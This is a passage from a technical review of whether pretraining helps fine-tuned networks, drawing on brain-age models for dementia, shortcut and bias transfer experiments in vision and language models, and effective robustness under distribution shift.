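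The second reason could matter a great deal in practice, because the network trained from scratch was never given scans from an unfamiliar scanner. Leonardsen and colleagues trained their network on a very diverse collection of scans, and they suggested that others could use it on new datasets without retraining or correction. Any advantage from that diversity would most likely appear at a hospital that had supplied no training data.

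Tan and colleagues also tested only one age network and one architecture. In *Do Transformers and CNNs Learn Different Concepts of Brain Age?*, Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues found no sign that the choice of deep-learning architecture changes which aspects of ageing a network learns. This makes it less likely that Tan and colleagues' result is specific to their architecture, although Siegel and colleagues studied brain age itself, not the use of brain-age features to classify dementia.

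### When few people have a diagnosis

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison using between 50 and 997 people for training and for deciding when to stop, to see whether pretraining helps more when labelled patients are scarce. The test groups stayed the same. The table's last column gives the lead that fine-tuning would have needed for a p-value below 0.05, calculated from the published averages and p-values.

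| People available | Frozen features | Fine-tuning | From scratch | Fine-tuning's lead over scratch | Lead needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.721 | 0.739 | 0.689 | 0.050 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.773 | 0.822 | 0.755 | 0.067 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.797 | 0.864 | 0.820 | 0.045 | 0.074 |
| 400 | 0.823 | 0.900 | 0.874 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| 997 | 0.841 | 0.928 | 0.925 | 0.003 | 0.013 |

Fine-tuning had the higher average at all eleven sample sizes that Tan and colleagues tried, but the difference was never significant. They concluded that age pretraining doesn't improve dementia classification even when the sample is small. Their evidence supports this conclusion well for a sample of 997 people but hardly at all for a sample of 50.

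A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good. A high p-value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. Whether the data rule out a large difference depends on how precisely the study measured the difference.

The precision depends on the statistical test. The 50 divisions reuse the same people, so their results are not independent, and treating them as independent would make the average look far more certain than it is. Tan and colleagues used a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which calculates the standard error of the average difference as

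standard error = s √(1/50 + n_test/n_train)

where s is the standard deviation of the difference across the 50 divisions, n_test is the number of people tested, and n_train is the number used for training. There were about 275 people in each test group. With only 50 people to train on, the second term is at least 5.5, and the standard error is more than twice s. Had the 50 results been independent, it would have been about a seventh of s.

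With 50 people, the test could not have detected any benefit of pretraining. The published p-value of 0.83 implies a standard error of about 0.23, so fine-tuning would have needed a lead of 0.47 in AUC for a significant result. Training from scratch already averaged 0.69, so even a perfect classifier, with an AUC of 1, would have led by only 0.31. A perfect classifier's scores would not have varied, which would have lowered the standard error, but the variation in the scores from scratch would still have kept the result from being significant.

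With 997 people, the same calculation puts the 95% confidence interval for fine-tuning's lead at about −0.010 to 0.016. The data therefore rule out anything more than a very small benefit or harm, at least for new people scanned on the same scanner models.

Fine-tuning with 100 people, an intermediate sample size, scored about the same as training from scratch with 200. If this difference is real, pretraining would halve the number of patients a researcher has to recruit, which would be valuable for a rare disease. Fine-tuning's consistent lead is some evidence that the difference is real, but weaker evidence than eleven separate studies would provide, because all the comparisons share the same test groups and draw their training data from the same people.

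The smallest samples also made training erratic. Of the 50 people, 40 were used for training and 10 for choosing when to stop. Those 10, five patients and five healthy people, form 25 patient-healthy pairs, so the AUC moves by 0.04 when one pair changes order. Both fine-tuning and training from scratch relied on this coarse measure to choose when to stop.

The frozen features show the pattern that Tahir and colleagues' theory predicts. They did slightly better than training from scratch with 50 and 100 people but worse from 200 onwards, and the gap became significant at 500. Between 400 and 997 people, their AUC rose by 0.018, compared with 0.051 for training from scratch.

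### Starting from dementia instead of age

Tan and colleagues' second task was to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia within three years. They matched 288 people who developed dementia with 288 who remained stable, none of whom were in the first task. The second task is harder because everyone already has some impairment and the network has to predict a future diagnosis from a single scan.

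A network trained from scratch had an AUC of only 0.60. The researchers then froze the 64 features of the network they had trained from scratch to recognise dementia, and trained a new linear head on them. This raised the AUC to 0.74, a significant improvement. The AUC was also 0.74 when they used the network pretrained on age and then fine-tuned on dementia.

A related classification task provided useful features, while age pretraining before that task added no detectable benefit. The amount of data can't explain the difference, because the dementia task used 997 people for training and model selection, and the age task used more than fifty times as many.

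The new head also needed far fewer labels when it used features from the dementia task. Trained on 50 people, it scored 0.73, well above a model trained from scratch on all 448 available people. A clinic with few records of who later developed dementia could therefore benefit from first training on people whose diagnosis is already known, provided its patients and scanners resemble those in the study.

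At full size, the difference between the two versions was −0.005, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.03, so a modest benefit of age pretraining is still possible. Such a benefit would also be hard to detect in this design, because the features always came from networks trained on all 997 people in the dementia task, even when the researchers reduced the data for the second task. That training could have replaced much of what age pretraining contributed.

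Tan and colleagues did not train a head for this task directly on the age network's original features, so their results don't show whether age pretraining alone would beat training from scratch. It might, given how badly training from scratch did, but dementia features would still be the natural alternative wherever diagnoses are available.

### Better age prediction can weaken the signal of disease

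Developers normally judge an age network by its error on healthy people. Bashyam and colleagues tested whether a lower error also makes the brain age gap more useful. They chose three versions of DeepBrainNet saved at successive points during training, with average training errors of 7.7, 5.9 and 3.7 years. They then corrected each version's gaps for age and compared the gaps of patients with those of healthy people.

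The middle version separated the groups best for all four conditions: Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment, schizophrenia and depression. The differences between versions were statistically significant only for the first two. The most accurate network was not the best one for detecting those two conditions, but three versions are too few to show what level of error is best.

Bashyam and colleagues suggest that a network fitted very closely to age learns not to use the parts of the brain that disease affects. Many people who seem healthy have early, hidden disease, so these parts make their ages harder to predict. A poorly fitted network might instead rely on something crude, such as the size of the brain's fluid-filled cavities, and miss subtler damage.

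A simple model shows how the middle version could win. Suppose that dementia raises the predicted age by m years on average, and that the prediction errors have a standard deviation of σ years in both groups. The AUC of the gap is then Φ(m/(σ√2)). With invented numbers:

| Version of the network | Rise caused by dementia, m | Spread of errors, σ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose fit | 6 years | 9 years | 0.68 |
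| Moderate fit | 5 years | 6 years | 0.72 |
| Tight fit | 2 years | 4 years | 0.64 |

Going from the loose fit to the moderate fit removes a lot of noise and little of the disease signal. The tight fit removes more noise, but the signal shrinks faster. The error on healthy people reflects only σ, so developers who choose the network with the lowest error can't see what happens to m.

Pacheco and colleagues found a similar conflict when they pretrained age networks on another brain task. They trained some networks to outline brain tumours, then trained all of them to predict the ages of healthy people in ADNI. They tried this with three kinds of starting network and repeated each version five times. Pretraining on tumours reduced the average error on the test group for all three kinds, from 3.36 to 3.28 years for the most accurate one.

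All versions produced gaps that separated healthy people from patients (p < 0.001). Separating people with Alzheimer's disease from people with mild cognitive impairment was harder, and tumour pretraining weakened the result. The average p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.036 for the most accurate kind of network, and from 0.063 to 0.171 for networks that had started from ImageNet.

The effect was more consistent when the researchers added healthy people to the training data. The added people, about 15% of the original number, came from the same phase of ADNI as the test group. The error fell to between 3.1 and 3.2 years for all six versions, but none of them could then separate the two patient groups significantly (average p-values ranged from 0.09 to 0.35). Pacheco and colleagues suspect that the networks had begun to overfit the images of healthy people.

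Because each comparison used the same test patients, a higher p-value indicates weaker separation. But p-values are a poor measure of how much weaker, and Pacheco and colleagues did not test whether the separation differed significantly between versions. Some p-values barely changed, such as one that rose from 0.046 to 0.051. When Tan and colleagues tried to improve the gap, they reduced the age error by almost a year, but the gap's AUC barely changed, which is a counterexample to a general rule.

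These experiments also concern only the gap. A network whose gap is a weaker sign of disease could still have more useful features, because a new head can give weight to features that barely affect the predicted age. Bashyam and colleagues had the saved versions of the network needed to test this, but they built their disease classifiers only from the one that predicted age best. It is therefore unknown whether a moderately accurate age network would also have been better to fine-tune.

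### Changing what the network predicts

Some researchers keep age as the target but change the input. *Enhancing brain age estimation with structural MRI and synthesized cerebral blood volume* describes a model that combines an ordinary scan with an artificial map of blood volume in the brain. Another network generates the map from the same scan, so the patient doesn't need an additional one. According to the study, brain age estimates from these maps strongly distinguish people whose mild cognitive impairment remains stable from those who get worse. The maps may make information about blood vessels already in the scan easier for an age network to use. A fair test of whether predicting age helps would be to train a classifier directly on the same maps and compare the results.

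Tan and colleagues mention biological age models trained to predict mortality instead of age, and suggest that a brain network trained this way might give better markers of specific diseases. Two people of the same age can have very different chances of surviving the next ten years, and training a network to predict only age does not reward it for telling them apart. Mortality labels are much scarcer than age labels, however, because researchers have to follow people for years.

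Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Wulan and colleagues pretrained the same architecture to predict a wide range of health and behavioural measures at once. With small datasets, the resulting features predicted new measures better than networks trained directly on those measures. Pretraining a network to predict numbers can therefore help, even with this architecture, when the numbers cover more than age.

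## How does a shortcut survive training on the second task?

Fine-tuning can remove a shortcut only if using the shortcut causes errors on the target data. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a network that estimates age from scans and relies on a mark left by one scanner. If the clinic's own scanner doesn't leave that mark, relying on it causes no errors on the clinic's scans, so training doesn't correct it. The shortcut reappears when the network is used on scans that carry the mark. In a linear model, we can calculate exactly what fine-tuning leaves behind.

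### Why some weights never change

A linear model gives an input x the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, or w·x for short. If fine-tuning minimises the squared difference between this score and a desired score y, each training example changes the weights as follows:

new w = old w + η(y − w·x)x

Here η is the step size, a small positive number. Since η(y − w·x) is also a number, every step adds a multiple of the input x to the weights. The same holds for the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, where y − p replaces y − w·x. The total change after any number of steps is therefore a weighted sum of the target inputs. The set of all such sums is called the span of the target data. Fine-tuning cannot change the weights in any direction at right angles to all the target inputs.

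If training with the squared loss continues until the error stops falling, the result is

final weights = w_target + (w_pre − P w_pre)

where w_pre stands for the pretrained weights and P w_pre for their projection onto the span, which is the part of them that lies within it. The term w_target also lies within the span and depends only on the target data. The bracket contains everything the model keeps from pretraining.

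A dataset of n examples spans at most n directions, so a linear model with 64 weights, fine-tuned on 50 people, keeps its pretrained weights in at least 14 directions. The same argument applies to a whole network to the extent that Yang and colleagues' small-change approximation holds, with the rates ∂f/∂wⱼ replacing the inputs. Tan and colleagues' network had thousands of times as many weights as there were people in the fine-tuning data, so under this approximation its weights keep their pretrained values in almost all directions. Most of these directions may never affect the network's output on a real scan, but one could correspond to the mark of a scanner that is absent from the target data.

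Weight decay shrinks the retained weights, but usually slowly. With a step size of 0.01 and a typical decay of 0.0005, 1,000 steps shrink them by about 0.5%.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two inputs, a sign of disease and a scanner mark, and a positive score means dementia. The mark is 0 on the clinic's scanner and either 1 or −1 on scanners elsewhere. After pretraining, the model's weights are 1 for the sign and 2 for the mark. In the clinic's data, every patient has the input (1, 0) and a desired score of 3, and every healthy person has the input (−1, 0) and a desired score of −3.

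The first patient scores 1, which is 2 too low. With a step size of 0.5, the weights change by 0.5 × 2 × (1, 0) = (1, 0) and become (2, 2). After the next example they are (2.5, 2), and they end up at (3, 2). The second weight stays at 2 because the second number in every input is 0. In the formula above, w_target is (3, 0) and the retained part is (0, 2).

On the clinic's scans, this model gives the same scores as one with weights (3, 0), so testing it on more of the clinic's patients can't reveal the problem. But at another hospital, a patient with a sign of 0.5 and a mark of −1 scores 3 × 0.5 + 2 × (−1) = −0.5, and the model misses the dementia. A model trained from scratch, with both weights starting at zero, would have ended at (3, 0) and scored this patient 1.5.

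The retained weight would help if the second input were a true sign of disease. For example, it could measure damage to a brain region, and everyone in the clinic's small sample might happen to have an average amount. A new patient with −0.5 on the first sign and 1 on the second would score 3 × (−0.5) + 2 × 1 = 0.5, which is correct. The model trained from scratch would give −1.5 and miss the disease. Fine-tuning preserves useful knowledge and shortcuts in the same way, and the target data can't show which the model has kept.

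If the target data include the mark and it is equally common among patients and healthy people, relying on it causes errors. Training then pushes the weight on the mark towards zero, and does so faster when more scans carry it. If half of them do, 100 steps with a step size of 0.1, each averaged over the whole dataset, reduce the weight from 2 to about 0.01. If only one scan in a hundred carries the mark, the same training leaves the weight at 1.81, although the weight on the disease sign has settled at 3. In that case, a researcher who stops training when the overall error levels off would keep most of the shortcut.

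### A yellow square planted in the source data

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues used the linear argument to motivate experiments on real networks. They built on 2017 work by Gu and colleagues, who planted a visual trigger in a stop-sign detector's training data and found that the detector still reacted to it after fine-tuning.

Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, without changing any labels. They trained a network on these images, then adapted it to other image datasets without the square. Next, they added the square to test images the network had classified correctly and measured the share it now got wrong. Because a square might confuse any network, they compared the results with those of networks pretrained on unaltered ImageNet.

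With frozen features, the network with the planted square was more sensitive to it on every target dataset. Fine-tuning all the weights reduced the effect but didn't remove it, though this may depend on the architecture. The main experiments used ResNet-18, a small network. When the researchers tried several other architectures on one target dataset, the shortcut transferred in all of them with frozen features, but full fine-tuning left them less sensitive to the square.

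In the experiments, planting the square in more images made the source network more sensitive to it, but sensitivity after transfer followed no clear trend. This differs from the linear model, which predicts that a stronger shortcut in the source network leaves a stronger one after transfer. Even a small share of altered images was enough for the shortcut to survive transfer, so a developer can't assume that a rare flaw in the pretraining data is harmless.

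The researchers then added the square to the target images at random, so that it appeared equally often in every class. This removed the fully fine-tuned network's sensitivity to the square, but the network with frozen features remained partly sensitive to it.

A likely reason is that the frozen layers had mixed the square with other information. Suppose the only feature available to a new head is h = s + 2m, where s is the true sign, m is the mark, and each is 1 or −1. In balanced data, where all four combinations of s and m are equally common, the best least-squares weight on h for a desired score of 3s is 0.6. A patient with s = 1 and m = −1 has h = −1, so the head gives a score of −0.6, which has the wrong sign. The head misclassifies half of all cases this way. Full fine-tuning can remove the mark from h by changing the 2 to 0. A new head can do as well only if another feature carries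 the mark separately. If that feature equals m, a weight of 3 on h and −6 on m cancels the mark and gives exactly 3s.

Networks sometimes keep such information separate. Kirichenko and colleagues overcame spurious correlations by retraining only the last layer. But Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, point out that this retraining used about 130,000 face images, far more than most people who reuse a network can collect.

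### Cues that nobody planted

Real shortcuts are rarely as simple as a yellow square, so Salman and colleagues also tested natural ones. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which people always appeared with the dogs and never with the cats. They then adapted it using 485 photographs of each animal without people. The adapted network remained highly sensitive to people in the image, both with frozen features and after full fine-tuning. As in the two-weight example, the target data contained nothing that could correct the network's reliance on the cue.

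In another experiment, the task was to classify faces as old or young. The source data had 5,000 men, 4,000 of them old, and 5,000 women, 4,000 of them young. The researchers adapted the network to three datasets of 10,000 faces. Women made up all, 80% or half of the faces in these datasets, and old and young faces were equally common within each gender. In every case, the network was more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced faces, even when all the weights could change during adaptation.

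Fine-tuning the full network on balanced target data removed its reliance on the yellow square but did not fully remove its reliance on gender. This may be because a square has little in common with the features of a dog, while hair, skin and face shape carry information about both gender and age, so training can't discard those features without losing accuracy.

The researchers had strengthened both of these links by selecting images. To test whether an ordinary pretrained network also passes on shortcuts, they searched one trained on unaltered ImageNet for patterns that pushed its predictions towards particular classes. A chain-like pattern made it predict "chainlink fence", and a yellow circle made it predict "tennis ball". They then adapted the network to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, none of them fences or tennis balls. Adding either pattern to the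 test images skewed the adapted network's predictions heavily towards certain classes, both with frozen features and after full fine-tuning. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 was not affected.

This comparison is good evidence that the sensitivity came from ImageNet. It doesn't show how much harm the sensitivity does in practice, which depends on how often such patterns appear in the images people classify.

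### Fragile patterns from ImageNet

A network can also inherit a reliance on patterns too faint for people to notice. An adversarial attack looks for a tiny change to an image that makes a network misclassify it, and features that such a change can easily disrupt are called non-robust. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, compared networks with and without ImageNet pretraining under the same attack. Two of their seven target datasets show the pattern, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographs of pet breeds:

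| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Under attack | Pets accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 95.4% | 57.3% | 60.6% | 40.2% |
| Frozen features | 78.5% | 0.0% | 86.5% | 3.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 95.5% | 1.3% | 89.8% | 15.7% |

On the pet photographs, pretraining greatly improved ordinary accuracy but also brought the fragility. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning barely improved ordinary accuracy and removed nearly all resistance to the attack.

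To find the source of the fragility, Zhang and colleagues used the pretrained network alone to construct a single faint pattern that causes errors on most images. The pattern also caused many errors in the fine-tuned networks, but hardly any in networks trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks must have kept some of the features that made the pretrained network vulnerable to the pattern. The loss of robustness tended to be greater when the target images differed more from ImageNet.

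The size of the difference depends on the attack, however. Under a stronger set of attacks, accuracy on the pet photographs fell to 5.6% for the network trained from scratch and 1.0% for the fine-tuned one, which removed most of the advantage of training from scratch. On a dataset of flowers, the fine-tuned network did better, at 11.4% against 3.5%. An attacker also searches for the most damaging change to an image, whereas the changes from a new scanner aren't chosen to cause errors. These results show that fine-tuning can leave fragile features in place, but they don't predict how a network will perform at another hospital.

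### How much the target data can correct

Wang and Russakovsky agree that fine-tuned networks can inherit shortcuts but are more optimistic about correcting them. They pretrained one network to classify faces by gender and three others on attributes such as wearing a hat. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each network to recognise 11 other attributes, using 1,024 images per attribute. They measured bias as the gap between men and women in the false positive rate, which is how often the classifier reports an attribute that isn't there.

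The network pretrained on gender was more biased than the others for four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and no more biased for the other seven. It was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was strongly linked to gender in the target data and when the attribute was harder to learn than gender.

The two-weight model shows how a shortcut can survive when it also predicts the disease in the target data. Suppose the clinic's patients all have the input (1, 1) and its healthy people all have (−1, −1), so that the mark always accompanies the disease. The pretrained weights (1, 2) already give the desired scores of 3 and −3, so training doesn't change them. Training from scratch would end at (1.5, 1.5), which relies less on the mark. For a patient without the mark, whose input is (1, −1), the model trained from scratch would give an undecided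 score of 0, while the pretrained model would give −1 and miss the disease.

More target data usually helped. The choice of pretrained network stopped mattering at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. But in a test on more complex photographs, which the researchers had selected for a strong link between objects and gender, going from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the gap between the pretrained networks. They suspect that the link was so useful for the target task that further training reinforced it.

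Changing the composition of the target data was more effective than adding more data. In one experiment, women made up only 20% of the faces with eye bags. Wang and Russakovsky raised this share in the fine-tuning data, by choosing different images or giving more weight to some existing ones, and left the test data unchanged. The starting network had been pretrained with MoCo, a method that doesn't use labels.

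| Women's share of faces with eye bags | AUC, different images | Gap in false positive rate | AUC, reweighted images | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.892 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.886 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

A moderate change in the composition of the target data removed much of the bias with little loss of accuracy. But part of the 0.46 gap came from the target data, which also linked eye bags with men. The experiment shows that the composition of the data can offset a bias, whatever its origin, but not that training erased what the network learned in pretraining.

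Wang and Russakovsky attribute their more hopeful conclusion to fine-tuning every layer, while Salman and colleagues froze layers. This fits the yellow square result, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the gender cue also survived full fine-tuning on balanced faces. The source tasks also differed, since one group pretrained on age with a misleading link to gender and kept age as the target, while the other pretrained on gender and then changed the task.

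The larger difference is in what the target data contained. Wang and Russakovsky's data always included both men and women, so training could correct the model's reliance on the cue. Training could not do this with the photographs of cats and dogs without people, and it cannot with data from a clinic that has a single scanner. Wang and Russakovsky's remedy also requires the researcher to know which cue to balance and to have it recorded for each image.

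### The same question in language models

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested bias transfer in RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. They fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations, using about 400,000 online biographies, and to recognise toxic comments, using about 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages.

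In the biographies, most of the bias came from the target data. The classifier recognised surgeons described as "he" 1.3 times as often as surgeons described as "she", and this ratio hardly changed when the researchers reduced the pretrained model's association between occupations and pronouns. A classifier trained without pretraining showed a very similar pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93. A researcher who looked only at the pretrained and fine-tuned models would have found bias in both and might have wrongly concluded that the pretrained model's bias had caused the fine-tuned model's.

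The toxicity task produced the clearest case of a model inheriting bias from pretraining. The classifier tended to label harmless comments toxic if they mentioned certain groups, for example with the word "gay". Steed and colleagues removed all mentions of such terms from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model's biases against the different terms hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the original and new biases. For a model without pretraining, the correlation was only 0.09.

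Removing a word from the target data, like using a clinic whose scanner leaves no mark, gives a pretrained model no new evidence about the cue, so the model keeps whatever it learned in pretraining. A model trained from scratch on the same data never learns an association with the word. Deleting a sensitive cue from the target data can therefore protect a new model from bias but leave a pretrained one as biased as before.

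Skipping pretraining to solve this problem would greatly reduce accuracy. On the original toxicity data, accuracy was 94.3% with pretraining and 67.4% without. Balancing the data was less effective than it had been for faces. When the researchers equalised the number of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation, the pretrained model's biases stayed almost the same. The pronouns were already absent from the text, so the model must have used other words that differ between the two groups, and balancing the number of biographies doesn't change how those words are used.

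### Tests on newer models

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question in larger language models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. The researchers used sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often a model linked each occupation with "he" than with "she". Across 40 occupations, the biases measured before and after adapting the models with written instructions had a correlation of at least 0.94.

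Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so this result can't show whether a bias survives further training. A comparison between the original models and versions fine-tuned to follow instructions is more relevant. For Mistral and Falcon, the correlation between the two versions was above 0.98, although fine-tuning reduced the bias somewhat.

A high correlation means that the same occupations remain the most biased, but the biases can still shrink a great deal. If every bias fell to a quarter of its size, the correlation would still be 1. In the smaller Llama model, the average bias on unambiguous sentences fell from 27.7 to 7.3 percentage points when the researchers used a prompt without examples. Sivakumar and colleagues also do not claim that the earlier bias causes the later one.

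The most recent evidence for vision models comes from *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026). The researchers studied a network pretrained on everyday photographs, which divides an image into small patches and uses components called attention heads to combine information from them. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head concentrated on the top left corner, where text was printed. When the researchers replaced that text with realistic image texture, the head's attention to the lungs increased in those images.

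They then fine-tuned all the layers on X-rays, and the head still concentrated on the corner in 121 of the 123 images. Training only the last two layers gave a similar result, but this is uninformative because the head comes before those layers and could not have changed.

Attention to the text doesn't prove that the diagnosis depends on it. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the attention head in a network already fine-tuned for diagnosis, 4.9% of predictions changed for images where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% changed for the others. Switching off two more heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. But the results are equally compatible with a network that attends to the text without using it. The attention to the text survived fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the network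 uses the text as a shortcut for diagnosis.

Many models that answer questions about images reuse a frozen vision network, most often CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that CLIP is more accurate on combinations of concepts that often appeared together in its pretraining data. It also reports the same pattern in larger models built on CLIP. Like the frozen networks with the yellow square, these models cannot change the features they inherit.

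However, a shortcut in an adapted model is not always inherited from pretraining. *StarFT* (2025), a study of how to fine-tune CLIP, observes that reliance on spurious cues often arises during fine-tuning. A small target dataset may contain misleading correlations that were absent from the much broader pretraining data. To establish that a shortcut was inherited, researchers need to compare models that differ only in their pretraining and are fine-tuned on the same target data, as in the comparisons with clean ImageNet or balanced faces.

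## Which changes in the data does pretraining protect against?

Pretraining protects against a change in the data if it reduces how much accuracy a network loses because of that change. A fine-tuned network often does better on unfamiliar data than a network trained from scratch, but this may only reflect better accuracy overall, since networks that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too. If pretraining raises a classifier's accuracy by five points both at its home hospital and at another one, the classifier still loses as much accuracy as before when it is moved.

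### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

Effective robustness separates the two effects. Researchers take many networks trained from scratch and plot each one's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. For many shifts the points lie close to a straight line, whatever the architecture or training settings, once both accuracies have gone through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the function Φ used earlier for AUCs. Φ⁻¹ turns 50% into 0, 69% into 0.5, 84% into 1 and 93% into 1.5. The line is

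Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

where a and b come from the fit. A pretrained network's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. For example, networks A and B below, both trained from scratch, give a line with a = 1 and b = −0.5:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
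|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from scratch | 69% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| B, from scratch | 84% | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| C, pretrained | 93% | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| D, pretrained | 84% | 76% | 69% | 7 points |

A hospital with the shifted data should choose C, the most accurate network on that data. But C has no effective robustness, because we would expect a network trained from scratch to do equally well on the shifted data if it reached 93% on ordinary data. D loses less accuracy than its performance on ordinary data predicts, so its pretraining protected it.

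The measure makes sense only if the line fits well. Whether a value is large also depends on how much the shift lowers accuracy. Four points is a lot if accuracy falls by five points, but little if it falls by 25.

### Unfamiliar inputs and biased data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues drew such lines using 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, then added 55 networks pretrained on other data and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings of the same classes. None had effective robustness above 1.80 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs that closely resembles the original. Too little pretraining is unlikely to explain the low effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, because the largest of these networks had a billion weights and was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

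In linear models, fine-tuning preserves pretrained weights only in directions that the target data don't cover. If real networks behave similarly, pretraining can help with out-of-support shifts, which bring new kinds of input, but not with in-support shifts.

The researchers tested this by altering ImageNet in four ways. In the tinted images, a colour makes up a quarter of each pixel's value.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type | Effective robustness of pretrained networks |
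|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half have a colour specific to their class, half a random colour | All have a random colour | In-support | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes are common and 500 are rare | The reverse | In-support | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Random colour | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

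The experiment used CLIP and one other pretrained network, fine-tuned in several ways, for instance by training a new head before the other layers. None of these methods helped with the in-support shifts. The baseline was weaker than in the first experiment because the points on each line came from one network at successive stages of training rather than from many different networks.

The result also depends on how far fine-tuning goes. CLIP did show effective robustness to the misleading tint when it was fine-tuned with very small steps or for few passes through the data, presumably because it had learned less from the biased images. But these settings generally lowered its accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images, so a developer seeking the best accuracy on ordinary images would not choose them.

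Natural shifts usually mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues separated them by training a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from the images in a shifted test set. For an image x, the classifier's probabilities give an estimate of how much more common such an image is in ImageNet than in the shifted set:

ratio = [P(ImageNet | x) / P(shifted | x)] × [number of shifted images / number of ImageNet images]

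They counted an image as unfamiliar if this ratio was below 0.2. With 100,000 ImageNet photographs and about 51,000 sketches, this cutoff means a sketch is unfamiliar if the classifier puts its probability of coming from ImageNet below roughly 30%.

On the sketches, and on a set of paintings, sculptures and cartoons called ImageNet-R, the pretrained networks had much more effective robustness on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones. The unfamiliar images were also harder, which left more room for improvement. Giving more weight to the easier unfamiliar images, so that both groups were equally difficult, reduced the difference but didn't remove it. The estimate for familiar sketches is imprecise because there were only 162 of them, so a single network's accuracy has a standard error of up to four percentage points. ImageNet-R, which has 588 familiar images, showed the same pattern.

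ImageNet-V2 fits this pattern less well. The classifier marked 8,080 of the dataset's 10,000 photographs as unfamiliar, yet pretraining hardly helped with those either. The researchers suggest that these photographs are harder examples of familiar things. An input's unfamiliarity therefore makes it possible for pretraining to help but doesn't guarantee it. Pretraining can also do harm, as when a model inherits the sensitivity to yellow circles from ImageNet.

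Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude, as a rule of thumb, that pretraining can help a model handle unfamiliar inputs but doesn't correct for biased training data. If these are separate problems, the benefits of addressing each should add up. They tested this on satellite images from different regions, training on images from 2002 to 2012 and testing on those from 2016 and 2017. They measured accuracy in the region where each model did worst. Pretraining gave some effective robustness, as did retraining the last layer on data balanced by region, and combining the two gave the most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, as one would expect if pretraining helped with the later years and balancing helped with the neglected regions.

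The two methods' effects were less distinct in a version with small tinted photographs, where every test image had both a random tint and an unfamiliar black border. The methods corrected many of the same images. Combining them gave the highest accuracy on the shifted images but not the highest effective robustness.

### Sixty-four images instead of a whole dataset

If pretraining handles unfamiliar inputs, the fine-tuning data may not need to be large or varied as long as they are unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell whether a person is blond. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A network that classified every man as non-blond would be right about 98% of men but wrong about every blond man, so the researchers divided people into blond women, non-blond women, blond men and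 non-blond men, and measured accuracy in the group where it was lowest.

CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA did little better on this measure than the line for networks trained from scratch. The researchers then fine-tuned it on just 64 images, made up of 32 photographs of women and an edited copy of each. An image-editing model changed blond hair to brown or black, and brown or black hair to blond. It also tended to alter other features, such as eye colour, so the researchers kept only the changes inside the hair region. Each face then appeared once with blond hair and once with non-blond hair, so only the hair could predict the label.

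The network fine-tuned on these 64 images was accurate and much more robust than the one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, even though the 64 images included no men. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but they were substantially less accurate, even with many more images, and generalized less well from women to men. Fine-tuning on 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also gave a robust network, but the edited pairs worked better.

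Using pairs has an advantage over balancing a known cue such as gender, because pairs balance everything that stays the same in both copies, including cues that nobody has noticed or recorded.

However, the experiment was easier than most clinical problems. The researchers built CLIP's initial classifier from the words "blond" and "non-blond", so it may have been able to do much of the task before training on the 64 images. The age network provides no such starting point for dementia. The researchers also chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 small datasets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images, which a clinic with only 64 scans could not do.

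### A shortcut that pretraining weakened

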